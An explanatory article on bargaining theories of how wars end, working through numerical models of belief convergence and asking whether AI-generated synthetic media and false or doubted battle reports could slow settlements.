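# Could AI-saturated information environments make wars harder to end?

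## What has to be settled before a war can end

War termination is the process by which the sides in a war stop fighting, whether through a settlement, a ceasefire or the defeat of one side. The historian Hew Strachan points out in *How do wars end?* (2026) that scholars have studied it less than the causes of war. The political scientist Hein Goemans helped launch the modern field with *War and Punishment* (2000), about why the First World War lasted so long. Much of the field treats war as a form of bargaining, in which two sides want the same thing, usually territory, and fight until they can agree on how to divide it. Their estimates of who would win therefore matter a great deal, as does anything that distorts them.

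Generative AI might distort the information people get during wars. Governments and their supporters now publish wartime synthetic media, meaning video, images, audio or text generated or altered with AI. In an AI-saturated information environment, synthetic media is so common that people cannot assume that what they see is genuine. Whether such an environment could make wars harder to end depends on what keeps wars going, and most accounts of that start from a puzzle about why wars happen at all.

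### The bargaining range

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon (1995) asked why states fight when fighting is costly. Whatever terms a war ends on, both sides would have done better to accept them at the start and avoid the loss of lives and money. To explain a war, one therefore has to show why the leaders could not find a deal that both sides preferred, as well as why war looked worthwhile to those who began it.

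Suppose that states A and B dispute a prize of size 1, such as a stretch of land, and that a settlement gives A the share x and B the rest. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability p. Fighting also causes losses of a to A and b to B, measured in the same units as the prize. War is therefore worth p − a to A, who will accept any share larger than that. War is worth 1 − p − b to B, who will let A have any share smaller than p + b. Both sides prefer any settlement with x between p − a and p + b to continuing the war. This bargaining range has width a + b, the combined losses from fighting, so there is always room for a deal as long as fighting causes some loss.

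In Fearon's example, two people can divide $100 by agreement, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each of them on average (half of $100, less $20), so any split that gives each more than $30 leaves both better off than fighting.

The result needs three assumptions: that the states know there is some true probability of victory, that they do not enjoy gambling, and that they can divide the prize. Fearon thought the third was less of a problem than it looks, since states can make up for an uneven split with money or concessions on other issues. The United States, for example, bought Alaska from Russia. He conceded that nationalism has made land harder to trade than it was for seventeenth-century princes. The costs a and b are relative to the value of the prize, so a government that thinks everything is at stake has a small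 a, which narrows the range of acceptable settlements.

Fearon was writing about how wars start, but the same arithmetic works on any day of a war if a and b stand for the costs still to come, excluding those already incurred. *Mutual Optimism and War* (Fey and Ramsay, 2007) describes how scholars of war endings use the same reasoning to argue that countries fight until their assessments of the likely outcome converge, and then they can settle.

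### When the two sides disagree

So far A and B have shared one estimate, p. Now let them differ. A thinks that A would win with probability pA, and B thinks that A would win with probability pB. A will take nothing less than pA − a, and B will give nothing more than pB + b. A deal exists only if A's minimum is no higher than B's maximum, which rearranges to

pA − pB ≤ a + b.

In words, the gap between the estimates must be no larger than the combined cost of fighting on.

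Suppose fighting costs each side 0.1 of the prize. If A puts its chance of winning at 0.7 and B puts A's chance at 0.4, A demands at least 0.6 of the prize and B will concede at most 0.5. No split satisfies both, because the gap between their estimates (0.3) exceeds their combined costs (0.2). If A's estimate falls to 0.6, the gap shrinks to 0.2 and only an even split satisfies both. The table compares these cases with two others, all with the same costs.

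| A's estimate that A wins | B's estimate that A wins | Gap | Least A will take | Most B will give | Is there a deal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | No |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes, just |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | No |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | No |

Belief convergence is the narrowing of that gap. The gap need not close completely for a settlement to be possible, because settling also saves both sides the costs of further fighting. A change in who is winning does not necessarily narrow it. Suppose that A loses a battle and both sides lower their estimates of A's chances by 0.2, as in the move from the first row of the table to the third. The terms have shifted in B's favour, but the two sides are as far apart as before. Goemans made this point about the Russian retreat from the Kharkiv region in the University of Rochester's *When will the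 war in Ukraine end?*, an interview from autumn 2022. He said Russia had probably become more pessimistic and Ukraine more optimistic, so the distance between their minimum demands might not have shrunk at all.

Rising costs can also make a deal possible. If the estimates stay at 0.7 and 0.4, both sides can accept a deal once each expects the rest of the war to cost it 0.15.

Mutual optimism means that both sides expect to do well, so their estimates cannot both be right. The idea comes from the historian Geoffrey Blainey, in *The Causes of War* (1973). Fearon quotes his best-known line, that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength." Neither side has to think it will probably win. In the last row of the table, A expects to lose, but B thinks A's position is even worse than A thinks it is, so they still cannot settle.

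Blainey attributed the optimism to national moods and to leaders' evasion of reality. *The Paradoxes of War*, Lehmann's review of the 2025 edition, gives Vladimir Putin's expectation of a quick victory in 2022 as a classic case. Fearon objected that this explains war by irrationality. Two fully rational leaders with the same information should reach the same estimate, so a lasting disagreement between rational leaders must come from private information, meaning what one side knows about its own strength or resolve that the other does not.

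Private information may not be enough to explain why states fight. Fey and Ramsay compare war to a bet on dice. Alice and Bob each roll a die, see only their own number, and may then agree to bet on who rolled higher, with a small fee for playing. Alice rolls a 4 and wants to bet. But Bob would not accept with a 3 or less, so if he accepts, her 4 can at best tie. She should therefore refuse with a 4, and so should he. The same reasoning then rules out betting with a 5, and finally with a 6, which could only tie another 6 and lose the fee, so nobody bets. By this argument, two rational states should each see the other's readiness to fight as evidence that their own chances are worse than they thought, and settle.

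Slantchev and Tarar, in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, reply that this result depends on the unrealistic assumption that either side can impose peace on an opponent who would rather fight. They go back to the usual model, in which one side makes an offer and the other takes it or fights. Suppose B does not know whether A is strong (a 0.7 chance of winning) or weak (0.4), and war again costs each side 0.1. A weak A would accept 0.3 of the prize, while a strong A would hold out for 0.6. B can offer 0.6 and be certain of peace, or offer 0.3 and risk war. B does at least as well by offering 0.3 whenever it puts the chance that A is strong at 0.6 or below. If B makes that offer and A is strong, war follows.

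In their model, a narrow gap between the two sides' estimates makes a settlement possible but not certain, which the simple formula misses. If B thinks A is equally likely to be strong or weak, B's average estimate of A's chances is 0.55. That is only 0.15 below a strong A's own estimate, within the limit of 0.2, and both would prefer a deal at 0.6 to war. B still makes the low offer, hoping to get more. A change in B's beliefs matters only if it crosses the threshold at which B switches offers. A false report that lowers B's confidence that A is strong from 0.9 to 0.8 changes nothing, but one that lowers it from 0.65 to 0.55 leads B to risk war by making the low offer.

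### Three obstacles to a settlement

Private information blocks a deal when each side also has reasons to bluff. A homeowner who sues a builder over a leaking roof knows how good her photographs and witnesses are, and the builder knows what his own records show. Each claims to have a strong case and discounts the other's claim, so they pay for a trial they could have avoided by settling. Fearon himself makes this comparison with lawsuits. His main wartime example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved, but the Russians would have had no reason to believe an announcement of this, and explaining how Japan meant to win would have spoiled the plan. To be convincing, a message about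 strength or resolve generally has to involve a sacrifice or risk that a weaker or less determined state would hesitate to accept.

A commitment problem exists when a deal fails because one side could not be trusted to keep it later, even if both agree on who is stronger. Two strangers may agree on the price of a used car and still not complete the sale because neither will hand over the money or the keys first. States have no court to enforce their bargains. Gessen (2022), in *How the War in Ukraine Might End*, retells Dan Reiter's example of Britain after the fall of France in 1940. Britain was losing and could not be sure of American help, but it fought on because it could not trust Nazi Germany to keep any deal. In an example from Fearon, both sides agree that A would win with probability 0.65 if it attacked first and 0.35 if B did. If war costs each side 0.1 of the prize, A will attack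 unless it gets at least 0.55, and B will attack unless A gets at most 0.45. No split meets both conditions, so at least one side would do better to attack whatever they agreed. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, traces this and several other cases to the same cause, a large and rapid shift in the balance of power. A ceasefire that gives one army time to rearm raises the same worry.

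Leaders also have domestic stakes that can differ from their country's. A manager who expects to be fired if her project fails may keep funding it long after she has stopped believing in it, because cancelling it guarantees the outcome she fears. Audience costs, the penalties leaders face at home for backing down, are one of the two constraints that *Domestic Constraints in Crisis Bargaining* (2021) adds to the standard model. Goemans collected data on the leaders of every warring country between 1816 and 1995. Democratic leaders who lost a war could expect, at worst, to lose office, and dictators could suppress their critics. According to Gessen's account, the dangerous leaders were those in between, who were repressive enough to fear exile or death after a defeat and too weak to prevent it. Such a leader may "gamble for resurrection" by fighting on for a small chance of victory. Goemans's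 example is Kaiser Wilhelm II, who met his war cabinet in November 1914, concluded that Germany could not win, and fought for four more years.

The bargaining formula can include this motive too. Let k be the punishment a leader suffers for anything short of victory. A leader who settles suffers k for certain, while one who fights on suffers it only if the war is lost, so the leader demands an extra p × k to settle. Suppose both sides agree that A has a 0.1 chance of winning, with costs of 0.1 each. A as a country would gain from any share above zero, and B would concede up to 0.2. But if A's leader fears a punishment three times as large as the value of the prize, he demands 0.3, so no deal is possible even though both sides agree on who is winning.

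### Where AI-made content could enter

AI-made content matters to this theory only if it changes the estimates of the people who decide, or the consequences they face for acting on those estimates. A clip that millions of people watch may do neither. In the 2026 war with Iran, according to the Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes and deepfakes*, the Iranian side put out Lego-style animations and obviously fabricated deepfakes to mock its opponents. Viewers don't learn how many warships are left from a cartoon of one sinking.

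AI may have only a limited effect. The University of Rochester's *The interpretation of information will determine Ukraine war* quotes Goemans and the political scientist Branislav Slantchev as writing that the war in Ukraine "cannot end while the two sides have wildly different expectations". But they also thought that the most credible new information comes from observed behaviour and the battlefield, and that people pay too much attention to what politicians say. Leaders who judge by behaviour and the battlefield should be hard to fool with a video. Powell doubts that missing information explains long wars at all. The 78 wars fought between states from 1816 to 1985 lasted about fifteen months on average, and only 13 went on for three years or more. Civil wars often last longer. Of the 123 that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years, and Powell cites Fearon's later finding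 that after a few years the fighters usually understand each other's capabilities and resolve quite well. Where distrust or a leader's fear of punishment keeps a war going, confusion about the front line adds little. Historical evidence is needed to judge how often past wars ended because beliefs converged.

Worse information does not always prolong a fight. Sorokin and Winter (2026), in *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation*, model two sides that keep escalating until one concedes or disaster strikes. Each side can only estimate what winning would be worth to it. When both estimates become more accurate, a peaceful end becomes more likely, because a side that learns it has little to gain gives up sooner and one concession is enough. But if the sides start out unequal, better information on one side alone can make peace less likely, so confusion on that side might help bring peace.

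Synthetic media could still slow a settlement in three ways. One is by distorting leaders' own assessments, if false reports reach the intelligence and briefings they use to judge their chances. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), Lin describes hypothetical nuclear crises in which AI does this, shapes perceptions more widely, and disrupts the signals that nuclear states send each other. In the formula, distorted assessments would change pA and pB.

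False reports can also raise k through public opinion, even if the leader believes none of them. A population that has watched months of invented victories may punish a leader who accepts a modest settlement.

The last route is a loss of trust in evidence and in messages between the sides, which can happen even if no one believes a fake. In April 2024 unknown people used AI to alter a photograph of an injured man at Al Shifa Hospital in Gaza so that he seemed to have a third leg, and others then shared it as proof that images of Palestinian victims were AI-generated. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) cites this as an example of the liar's dividend, the advantage people gain by dismissing true evidence as fake because fakes are known to be common. Belligerents could likewise doubt genuine loss reports or genuine footage of a ceasefire violation, which would leave each side with its old estimate.

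## How fighting teaches each side about the other

If a war begins because two sides disagree about their relative strength, the fighting may settle the disagreement. Wagner (2000), in *Bargaining and War*, objected to explaining war as the result of a choice leaders make before it starts. In his model the two sides can still reach a settlement once fighting has begun, so war is part of the bargaining. The usual explanation for why states must fight before they can agree is that each side needs information about the other that it can get only by fighting, or by seeing whether the other is willing to continue.

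Wagner did not work out how rational states would behave in his model when they are uncertain about each other, as Langlois and Langlois (2011) point out in *Does the Principle of Convergence Really Hold?* Other political scientists soon worked this out in models of their own. In Darren Filson and Suzanne Werner's *A Bargaining Model of War and Peace* (2002), one state makes all the offers without knowing how strong its opponent is. Each battle uses up both sides' limited resources, so fighting changes the balance of power as well as revealing it. They solved the model for a war of at most two battles. In *The Dynamics of Bargaining and War* (2007), they conceded that this setting was simple and began to extend it.

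Robert Powell's *Bargaining and Learning While Fighting* (2004) also lets only the uninformed state make offers, and each round of fighting carries a fixed chance that one side collapses. In both models the uninformed state starts with a low offer and raises it each time the other side refuses. Weak opponents accept early, so an opponent that keeps refusing is probably strong. Smith and Stam's *Bargaining and the Nature of War* (2004) models war as a random walk, in which each battle moves the front one step towards one side's defeat and the two sides learn only from the battles.

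*The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations* (Slantchev 2003) models a war in which both sides make offers and learn from both the offers and the battles. Its principle is that war stops being useful once it no longer gives the two sides information, and they can then settle. They need to agree only on roughly how likely each outcome is, not on who would eventually win.

### Battles and offers

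A weak army can claim to be strong, but it cannot keep winning six battles in ten if its real chance is four in ten. Slantchev therefore treats battle results as a signal of relative strength that the opponent cannot manipulate. The signal is noisy because weak armies sometimes win, and commanders may also form very different views of how well each army fought. In his model, a run of victories or defeats alone never makes a side completely certain about its opponent.

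A refused offer can be more informative than a battle, because in these models a state that refuses has to fight again, which a strong state is more willing to do. In a numerical example from Slantchev (2006), a correction to *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations*, one side does not know whether its opponent is very strong or only moderately strong. It would win 15% of its battles against a very strong opponent and 75% against a moderately strong one. It starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that its opponent is very strong. Losing a battle raises that figure to 27%, and winning one lowers it to 2%. If it instead makes an offer that only a moderately strong opponent would accept, a refusal raises the figure from 10% to 100%.

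The uninformed side can do better on average by making an offer that a very strong opponent would refuse. Suppose it is six steps from defeat and four from victory. It could propose to keep 0.32 of the prize, which either opponent would accept, or 0.35, which the very strong opponent would refuse. Because it thinks it probably faces the weaker one, proposing to keep 0.35 is worth 0.34 to it on average. It makes that proposal, and one time in ten the opponent refuses and they fight another battle.

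The jump to certainty depends on the uninformed side knowing exactly which terms each kind of opponent would refuse, and real negotiators rarely know that. When the informed side makes the proposal in the same example, both kinds of opponent demand the whole prize, so the uninformed side learns nothing from the demand. In a 2003 article, Slantchev argued that a strong state would identify itself with a demand it knew the other side would reject, while a moderately strong one would propose acceptable terms. His proof contained an error, and the correction shows that this can still happen, but under narrower conditions. He maintains that the article's conclusions stand.

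Slantchev also found that uncertainty about strength helps weak states and hurts strong ones. A weak state gets better terms because the other side cannot rule out that it is strong, while a strong state has to fight to show that it isn't bluffing. He therefore expected strong states to want their strength known and weak ones to resist having theirs known. A weak state can even gain from a short war that it would lose if the fighting continued.

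A state may reveal something about itself by agreeing to talk. In the model of Mastro and Siegel (2023), when a state opens negotiations, its enemy becomes more likely to think the state lacks resilience, and so more likely to escalate. Some governments also use talks to buy time, according to *Words of War*, which makes an offer to negotiate harder to interpret. Bargaining also gives away information, which Slantchev thought might explain why many states avoid talks until after an armistice.

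Accepting an offer can be dangerous too. In his 2007 manuscript *Fighting Rather than Bargaining*, Fearon considers a government at war with rebels who may be weak or strong. If weak rebels accepted a modest offer, they would reveal their weakness, and the government could then go back on the deal. Weak rebels therefore refuse, as strong ones do, and the government can learn which kind it faces only from the fighting. If the rebels hold out long enough, the government stops trying to find out and makes an offer that both kinds would accept.

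Langlois and Langlois question whether rivals would make gradually better offers. In most of these models, a side that turns down an offer must wait a fixed time before it can bargain again, and the losses from that delay encourage it to accept. If both sides can make or accept offers at any moment, that pressure disappears. The rivals then hold extreme positions, each hoping the other will give in, until they have fought much of the war. Their model leaves out uncertainty about military capabilities, so it does not test how much armies learn from battles.

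### A worked example

In the calculation below, the two sides learn only from battles. Suppose A is either strong or weak. If A is strong, it wins each battle with probability 0.6 and would win the whole war with probability 0.7. If A is weak, these probabilities are 0.4 and 0.3. A puts the chance that it is strong at 0.9, and B puts it at 0.3. Each side would lose the equivalent of 0.1 of the prize by fighting on.

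A therefore puts its chance of winning the war at 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66. B puts A's chance at 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. The gap of 0.24 exceeds the combined costs of 0.2, so they reach no deal.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief from evidence, is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a statement are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so A's 0.9 becomes odds of 9, and B's 0.3 becomes odds of 3/7, or about 0.43. Each side multiplies its odds by the likelihood ratio of the evidence, which is how many times more probable that evidence is if A is strong than if A is weak. A victory for A has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. A defeat has a ratio of 0.4/0.6, or two thirds, which exactly cancels one victory. Only A's net wins matter, so six victories and four defeats have the same effect as two victories.

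Two net wins multiply both sides' odds by 2.25, so A's odds rise to 20.25 (a probability of 0.95) and B's rise to 0.96 (a probability of 0.49). The table gives the results for other numbers of net wins, assuming that the battles do not change A's real strength and that the cost of fighting on stays the same.

| A's net wins | A's belief that A is strong | B's belief that A is strong | A's estimate that A wins the war | B's estimate that A wins the war | Gap | Is there a deal? |
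|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.22 | No |
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.24 | No |
| −1 | 0.86 | 0.22 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.25 | No |
| −2 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.26 | No |
| −3 | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.25 | No |
| −4 | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.22 | No |
| −5 | 0.54 | 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.20 | Yes, just |

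Two net wins are enough to open a narrow bargaining range. A will take no less than about 0.58 of the prize, and B will give up to about 0.60. The two sides can settle even though they are still far from agreeing. A is almost sure that it is strong, while B thinks the chance that A is strong is about even. Each side also thinks it is more likely than not to win the war, though B only slightly, since it puts A's chance of winning at just under a half before rounding.

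A's defeats at first push the two sides further apart. After one net loss, A's belief that it is strong falls by only 0.04, because A was nearly certain of it, while B's belief that A is strong falls by 0.08. B therefore raises its demands faster than A lowers its own. It takes five net losses before there is a settlement both sides would accept, and at that point A would settle for about 0.42.

A strong A's lead grows by an average of 0.2 wins per battle, so it needs ten battles on average to get two ahead. Sometimes an unlucky strong A falls five behind first, which also makes a deal possible. Counting both outcomes, a deal becomes possible after an average of about seven battles if A is strong and about eleven if A is weak. A weak A has a 41% chance of getting two ahead before it falls five behind. If it does, it can obtain nearly 0.6 of the prize, though continuing the war would really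 be worth only 0.2 to it.

### Reading the same battles differently

The example works because both sides see the same results and apply the same likelihood ratios to them. Suppose instead that A blames its defeats on bad weather, and B blames its defeats on surprise attacks that A could not repeat. Each then learns only from its own victories. After six wins for A and four for B, A's odds are 9 × 1.5⁶, or about 103, and B's are 0.43 divided by 1.5⁴, or about 0.08. The gap between their estimates of the war grows from 0.24 to 0.36. If both had read the ten battles the same way, they could have settled. False battle reports might have a similar effect even on people who reason well.

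Most game theorists assume a common prior, meaning that rational sides start from the same beliefs and come to differ only through private information. The models of Powell, Slantchev, and Filson and Werner make this assumption, with one side knowing its own strength and both knowing the odds from which the other side starts. Smith and Stam dropped it and let the two nations begin with different beliefs about who would prevail, as A and B do in the worked example, at 0.9 and 0.3. With a common prior, A and B could not keep those beliefs once each knew the other's figure, for the same reason that nobody bets in the dice game.

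Fey and Ramsay (2005), in *The Common Priors Assumption*, objected that attributing war to different starting beliefs explains little unless one also explains why the beliefs differed. In their view, education, culture and experience are all information, and a theory of how states learn should treat them that way. Smith and Stam (2006) rejected the criticism and defended their departure from the common prior assumption. The choice of assumption matters less for war termination than it might seem, because Fey and Ramsay show that the same news can move two rational sides' beliefs apart even with a common prior.

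In one example, there are six equally likely states of the world, and A would win a war in states 1 and 2. The true state is 2. A's private information has narrowed the possibilities to states 2, 5 and 6, and B's has narrowed them to 2, 3 and 5, so both give A a one-in-three chance of winning. Then both learn that state 3 is false. A had already ruled it out and stays at one third, but B moves up to one half, so the news has made them disagree. Further news would eventually bring their estimates back together, but the war would do damage in the meantime.

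Fey (2015), in *Learning to Fight*, found that even accurate news that leaves a side less uncertain can make war more likely. In his model one country makes a single demand, and its opponent, which knows who would probably win, accepts or fights. The first country begins by treating every chance of victory from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If fighting does each side damage worth 0.1 of the prize, Fey's formulas imply that the first country demands 0.9 of the prize and that the opponent refuses with probability 0.8. If the first country loses a skirmish before making its demand, it demands only 0.7, but it also comes to think that a strong opponent is much more likely, and the probability of refusal rises to 0.84. If it wins the skirmish, the probability falls to 0.67. The two results are equally likely, so on average the skirmish lowers the risk of war to about 0.76, even though a loss raises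 it.

With enough signals, the danger disappears because the country learns the true odds. But Fey shows that for some values of the costs, even a long series of signals can be very likely to leave the risk of war higher than it was at the start. A real war could therefore go through many battles before the fighting helps.

Some kinds of uncertainty may be hard to remove by fighting. *Slow to Learn*, an article in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, considers a state that does not know how much its opponent wants to conquer it. When the two bargain during a war, the opponent does not fully reveal how ambitious it is, and the two sides' beliefs do not converge as they usually would.

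### A losing side that expects to recover

Battles give evidence of each side's current strength, but a government deciding whether to settle also has to consider future strength. A side may accept that it is weaker today and still expect new recruits, foreign weapons or a better commander to change that.

These models differ in how far a losing side can recover. Powell's model of learning while fighting doesn't allow recovery, because each side's chance of collapse never changes. In Filson and Werner's model, each battle uses up resources, so a side that has lost many soldiers cannot simply replace them. In Smith and Stam's random-walk model, a side can regain lost ground by winning later battles. In Wagner's account, a losing side has a reason to wait if it expects better terms later, because bargaining can continue as long as the war does.

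Slantchev distinguishes between an army's position and its chance of winning the next battle. A strong state that has lost a battle may refuse to settle until it has won one, because the terms depend partly on each side's position at the time of signing. In his 2006 example, a side facing a very strong opponent can propose to keep 11% of the prize when it is one step from defeat and 50% when it is one step from victory. Because position affects the terms, both armies have a reason to attack just before talks. Slantchev also notes that innovations during a war can change the balance of strength. They prolong the war if the state that has grown stronger rejects terms it would have accepted earlier, and shorten it if the weaker state finds that it can no longer win concessions.

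B may keep fighting even when both sides expect A to recover. Suppose the prize matters for ten years, and both sides agree that A would win with probability 0.4 now and 0.7 a year from now. Each side would lose 0.1 of whatever is then at stake by fighting. If B fights now, it can expect 0.5 of the prize. If it makes peace, it can get at most the whole prize for one year, worth 0.1. After that, A will accept no less than 0.6 of the remaining nine years, which leaves B at most 0.36. Peace is therefore worth at most 0.46 to B, so B fights on although both sides agree about everything. If A needed three years to recover, peace could be worth up to 0.58 to B, and a deal would be possible. The one-year case is an example of the commitment problem that Powell traces to large, rapid shifts in power, and better information would not solve it.

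The two sides may also disagree about whether the recovery will come. In the worked example, a deal had just become possible once A had fallen five battles behind. Suppose A now expects foreign weapons to raise its chance of winning by 0.1, whatever its strength, and B expects no weapons. The gap between their estimates goes back up to about 0.3, and A must fall eight battles behind before a deal is possible again. If A expects the weapons to add 0.25, no number of defeats will make a deal possible. The results of battles fought before the weapons arrive are equally likely whether or not the weapons are coming, so they don't change either side's belief about that.

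A and B have to judge these questions from other evidence, such as a foreign government's promises or reports of factory output. Slantchev placed intelligence and public opinion somewhere between battles and offers as sources of information, and left open how states interpret them during a war.

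## How false or doubtful information slows learning

In the worked example, A and B saw every battle result correctly. A strong A won six battles in ten and a weak A won four, so each victory by A multiplied the odds that A was strong by 1.5. Leaders in a real war also depend on reports of events they did not see, such as enemy casualties or a fight far from headquarters, and some of those reports are false. How much the false reports slow learning depends largely on what each side knows about them.

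### Random reports

Suppose half of all battle reports are true and the other half are random, with victory and defeat equally likely. Both sides know this but cannot tell which reports are true. If A is strong, the probability that a report is of a victory for A is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.55. If A is weak, the probability is 0.45. A reported victory therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22, compared with 1.5 for a victory that both sides saw.

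With accurate reports, A and B could settle once A was two wins ahead. Now A must be four ahead, because a lead of three leaves the gap between their estimates just above the limit of 0.2. A strong A also builds its lead more slowly, because its reported wins exceed its reported losses by an average of only 0.1 per battle, compared with the true figure of 0.2. It needs about 4/0.1 = 40 battles to get far enough ahead, up from 2/0.2 = 10.

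The same calculation works for any amount of noise. Suppose a battle is reported as a victory for A with probability 0.5 + d if A is strong and 0.5 − d if A is weak. Each net win then adds ln[(0.5 + d)/(0.5 − d)], or about 4d when d is small, to the logarithm of the odds that A is strong. A strong A gains 2d net wins per battle on average, so the log odds rise by about 8d² per battle. Halving d cuts that rate to a quarter. If nine reports in ten were random, d would fall from 0.1 to 0.01, and the two sides would need about 1,000 battles to learn what they could have learned from ten accurate reports.

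False reports do less harm when they appear alongside true ones instead of replacing them. Suppose each battle produces one true report and one random one. If the two agree, they are as informative as the true report alone, and if they conflict, they cancel out. Half the battles therefore provide no information, and learning takes twice as long. With nine random reports for every true one, learning takes about ten times as long, compared with a hundred times if random reports replaced nine in ten true ones. The first case probably fits generative AI better, because it makes fakes easier to produce but doesn't stop anyone from publishing true reports.

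The table shows the average time before a deal becomes possible, either because A has pulled far enough ahead or fallen far enough behind. The last column gives the chance that a weak A gets the good terms, nearly 0.6 of the prize, through lucky results.

| What both sides see | Battles needed if A is strong | Battles needed if A is weak | Chance that a weak A gets the good terms |
|---|---|---|---|
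| Only true reports | 7 | 11 | 41% |
| One true and one random report per battle | 15 | 21 | 41% |
| One report per battle, half of them random, and both sides know it | 29 | 42 | 41% |
| One report per battle, half of them random, and both sides believe them all | 9 | 11 | 56% |

In the last row, where nobody suspects the fakes, both sides go on multiplying the odds by 1.5 and reach a deal almost as soon as they would have with true reports, but they more often agree on terms that do not match A's real strength. The delay in this example comes from knowing that many reports are false. Unsuspected fakes leave the timing almost unchanged only if both sides believe the same ones, which is unlikely when each side produces its own.

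### A bias that both sides know about

If A's government always announces three times the true number of enemy dead, B can divide by three and lose no information. But if A announces a victory after every battle it wins and half the battles it loses, a strong A announces victories after 80% of its battles and a weak A after 70%, so an announced victory has a likelihood ratio of only 1.14. An admitted defeat still has a ratio of two thirds, the same as a real defeat, because A admits only real defeats. B is not misled on average, but it takes about three times as long to learn whether A is strong.

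Both sides would still eventually agree. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) starts from the standard result that two people who see the same long series of signals will come to agree, even if their initial beliefs were very different. Both must know how often each signal appears under each hypothesis, and neither can have ruled out the truth at the start. In the example, A's share of announced victories would settle near 80% or near 70%, and anyone who knew A's habits could tell from that share whether A was strong.

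B also needs to know whether a weak A exaggerates more than a strong one. Suppose a strong A wins 60% of its battles and reports them truthfully, while a weak A wins 40% and claims a third of its defeats as victories. Both then announce victories after 60% of their battles, so the announcements reveal nothing about A's strength. A weak A has a clear incentive to lie that much. *Mis-, Dis-, and Malinformation* (Warin, 2025) relates this to the "cheap talk" model of Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel (1982), in which lying carries no direct penalty and messages can become meaningless when the sender and the receiver want very different things. Meaningless announcements don't change either side's estimates.

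The two sides' beliefs can move apart if they discount the same announcement by different amounts. In an article that discusses the First World War, the economist Roger Myerson (2021) gives one reason they might, which is that leaders who can keep beliefs consistent within their own society can create inconsistent beliefs between countries at war.

### Doubts about the source

In the earlier example, A's and B's beliefs moved apart because each side explained away all its defeats, but partial doubt can also move them apart. Suppose A fully trusts reports of its victories but treats reports of its defeats as if half of them were random. Each victory then multiplies A's odds of being strong by 1.5, and each defeat multiplies them by 0.82, when the correct figure for accurate reports is 0.67. Five victories and five defeats should cancel out, but A's belief that it is strong rises from 0.9 to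 0.96. If B doubts reports of its own defeats in the same way, its belief that A is strong falls from 0.3 to 0.13, and the gap between their estimates of the war widens from 0.24 to 0.33.

On average, A becomes more confident that it is strong as long as it wins more than a third of its battles. Even a weak A wins 40% of them, so its mistaken confidence would grow steadily as the fighting continued.

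A is inconsistent here because it doubts only the reports it dislikes. But two sides that apply Bayes' rule consistently can also reach very different conclusions if they have to judge the source and the war from the same reports. Suppose A and B both follow one news outlet. Each thinks there is an 80% chance that the outlet is honest and a 20% chance that it reports a defeat for A four times in five, whatever happens on the battlefield. The outlet then reports eight defeats for A and two victories.

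If both were sure the outlet was honest, A's belief that A is strong would fall from 0.9 to 0.44, and B's belief that A is strong would fall from 0.3 to 0.04. Their estimates of the war would be 0.16 apart, and they could settle. With the 20% doubt, A's belief falls only to 0.80 and B's to 0.16. Their estimates are 0.26 apart, slightly more than at the start, so they cannot settle. Because A expected more victories, it now puts the chance that the outlet is dishonest at 78%, while B puts it at 46%. If the outlet kept reporting four defeats in five, both would eventually be convinced that it was dishonest, and their beliefs would return to 0.9 and 0.3.

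Acemoglu and colleagues give an example from nuclear inspections. Traces of radioactive material at three sites in a country would look like proof of a secret weapons programme. But if inspectors found traces everywhere they looked, they would start to suspect their instruments.

Their main result is that people can disagree permanently even if each has only a tiny doubt about the signals. Suppose two observers are almost certain that the reports are informative, but one expects A, if strong, to report victories 60% of the time and the other expects 61%. Each allows a very small chance that the reports mean nothing. After an enormous number of reports, the share announcing victories settles at 60%. The first observer is now convinced that A is strong. The second, who expected 61%, decides that the reports are meaningless and goes back to their original belief. Before the reports arrive, each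 observer is nearly certain that they will learn the truth and the other will not. If they begin by putting the chance that A is strong at one third and two thirds, their final beliefs will differ by at least a third. If both begin at one half, each expects their final beliefs to differ by a half.

The two observers do come to agree that 60% of next month's reports will announce victories, but they draw different conclusions from this about A's strength.

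Two further findings in the same article limit what this means for wars. First, the disagreement can last if the probability people give to very surprising figures shrinks slowly as the figures get more extreme, but it disappears if that probability shrinks as fast as in a normal distribution. Second, if the observers' doubts are small enough, their beliefs stay close together for a long time before diverging. It takes thousands of reports to tell a rate of 60% from one of 61%, and few wars have that many battles. Slight doubts about the evidence should therefore matter little in practice, whereas the 20% doubt about the news outlet prevented a deal after ten reports. AI-made content would have to make people substantially less sure of what they see before this mechanism could prolong a war.

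Even when reports are true, two governments can read the same stalemate in opposite ways. Friedman (2013), in *Cumulative Dynamics and Strategic Assessment*, a study of American military decisions in Iraq, Vietnam and the American Indian Wars, criticizes models of learning for treating battles as repeated independent trials. If the effects of fighting build up over time, early failures need not make planners pessimistic. In a model of a government fighting rebels, Krainin, Thomas and Wiseman (2020), in *Rational Quagmires*, found that the government may even become more optimistic after early failures, because it thinks the rebels must be close to collapse. They use the model to help explain the American war in Vietnam.

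### When slower learning shortens a dispute

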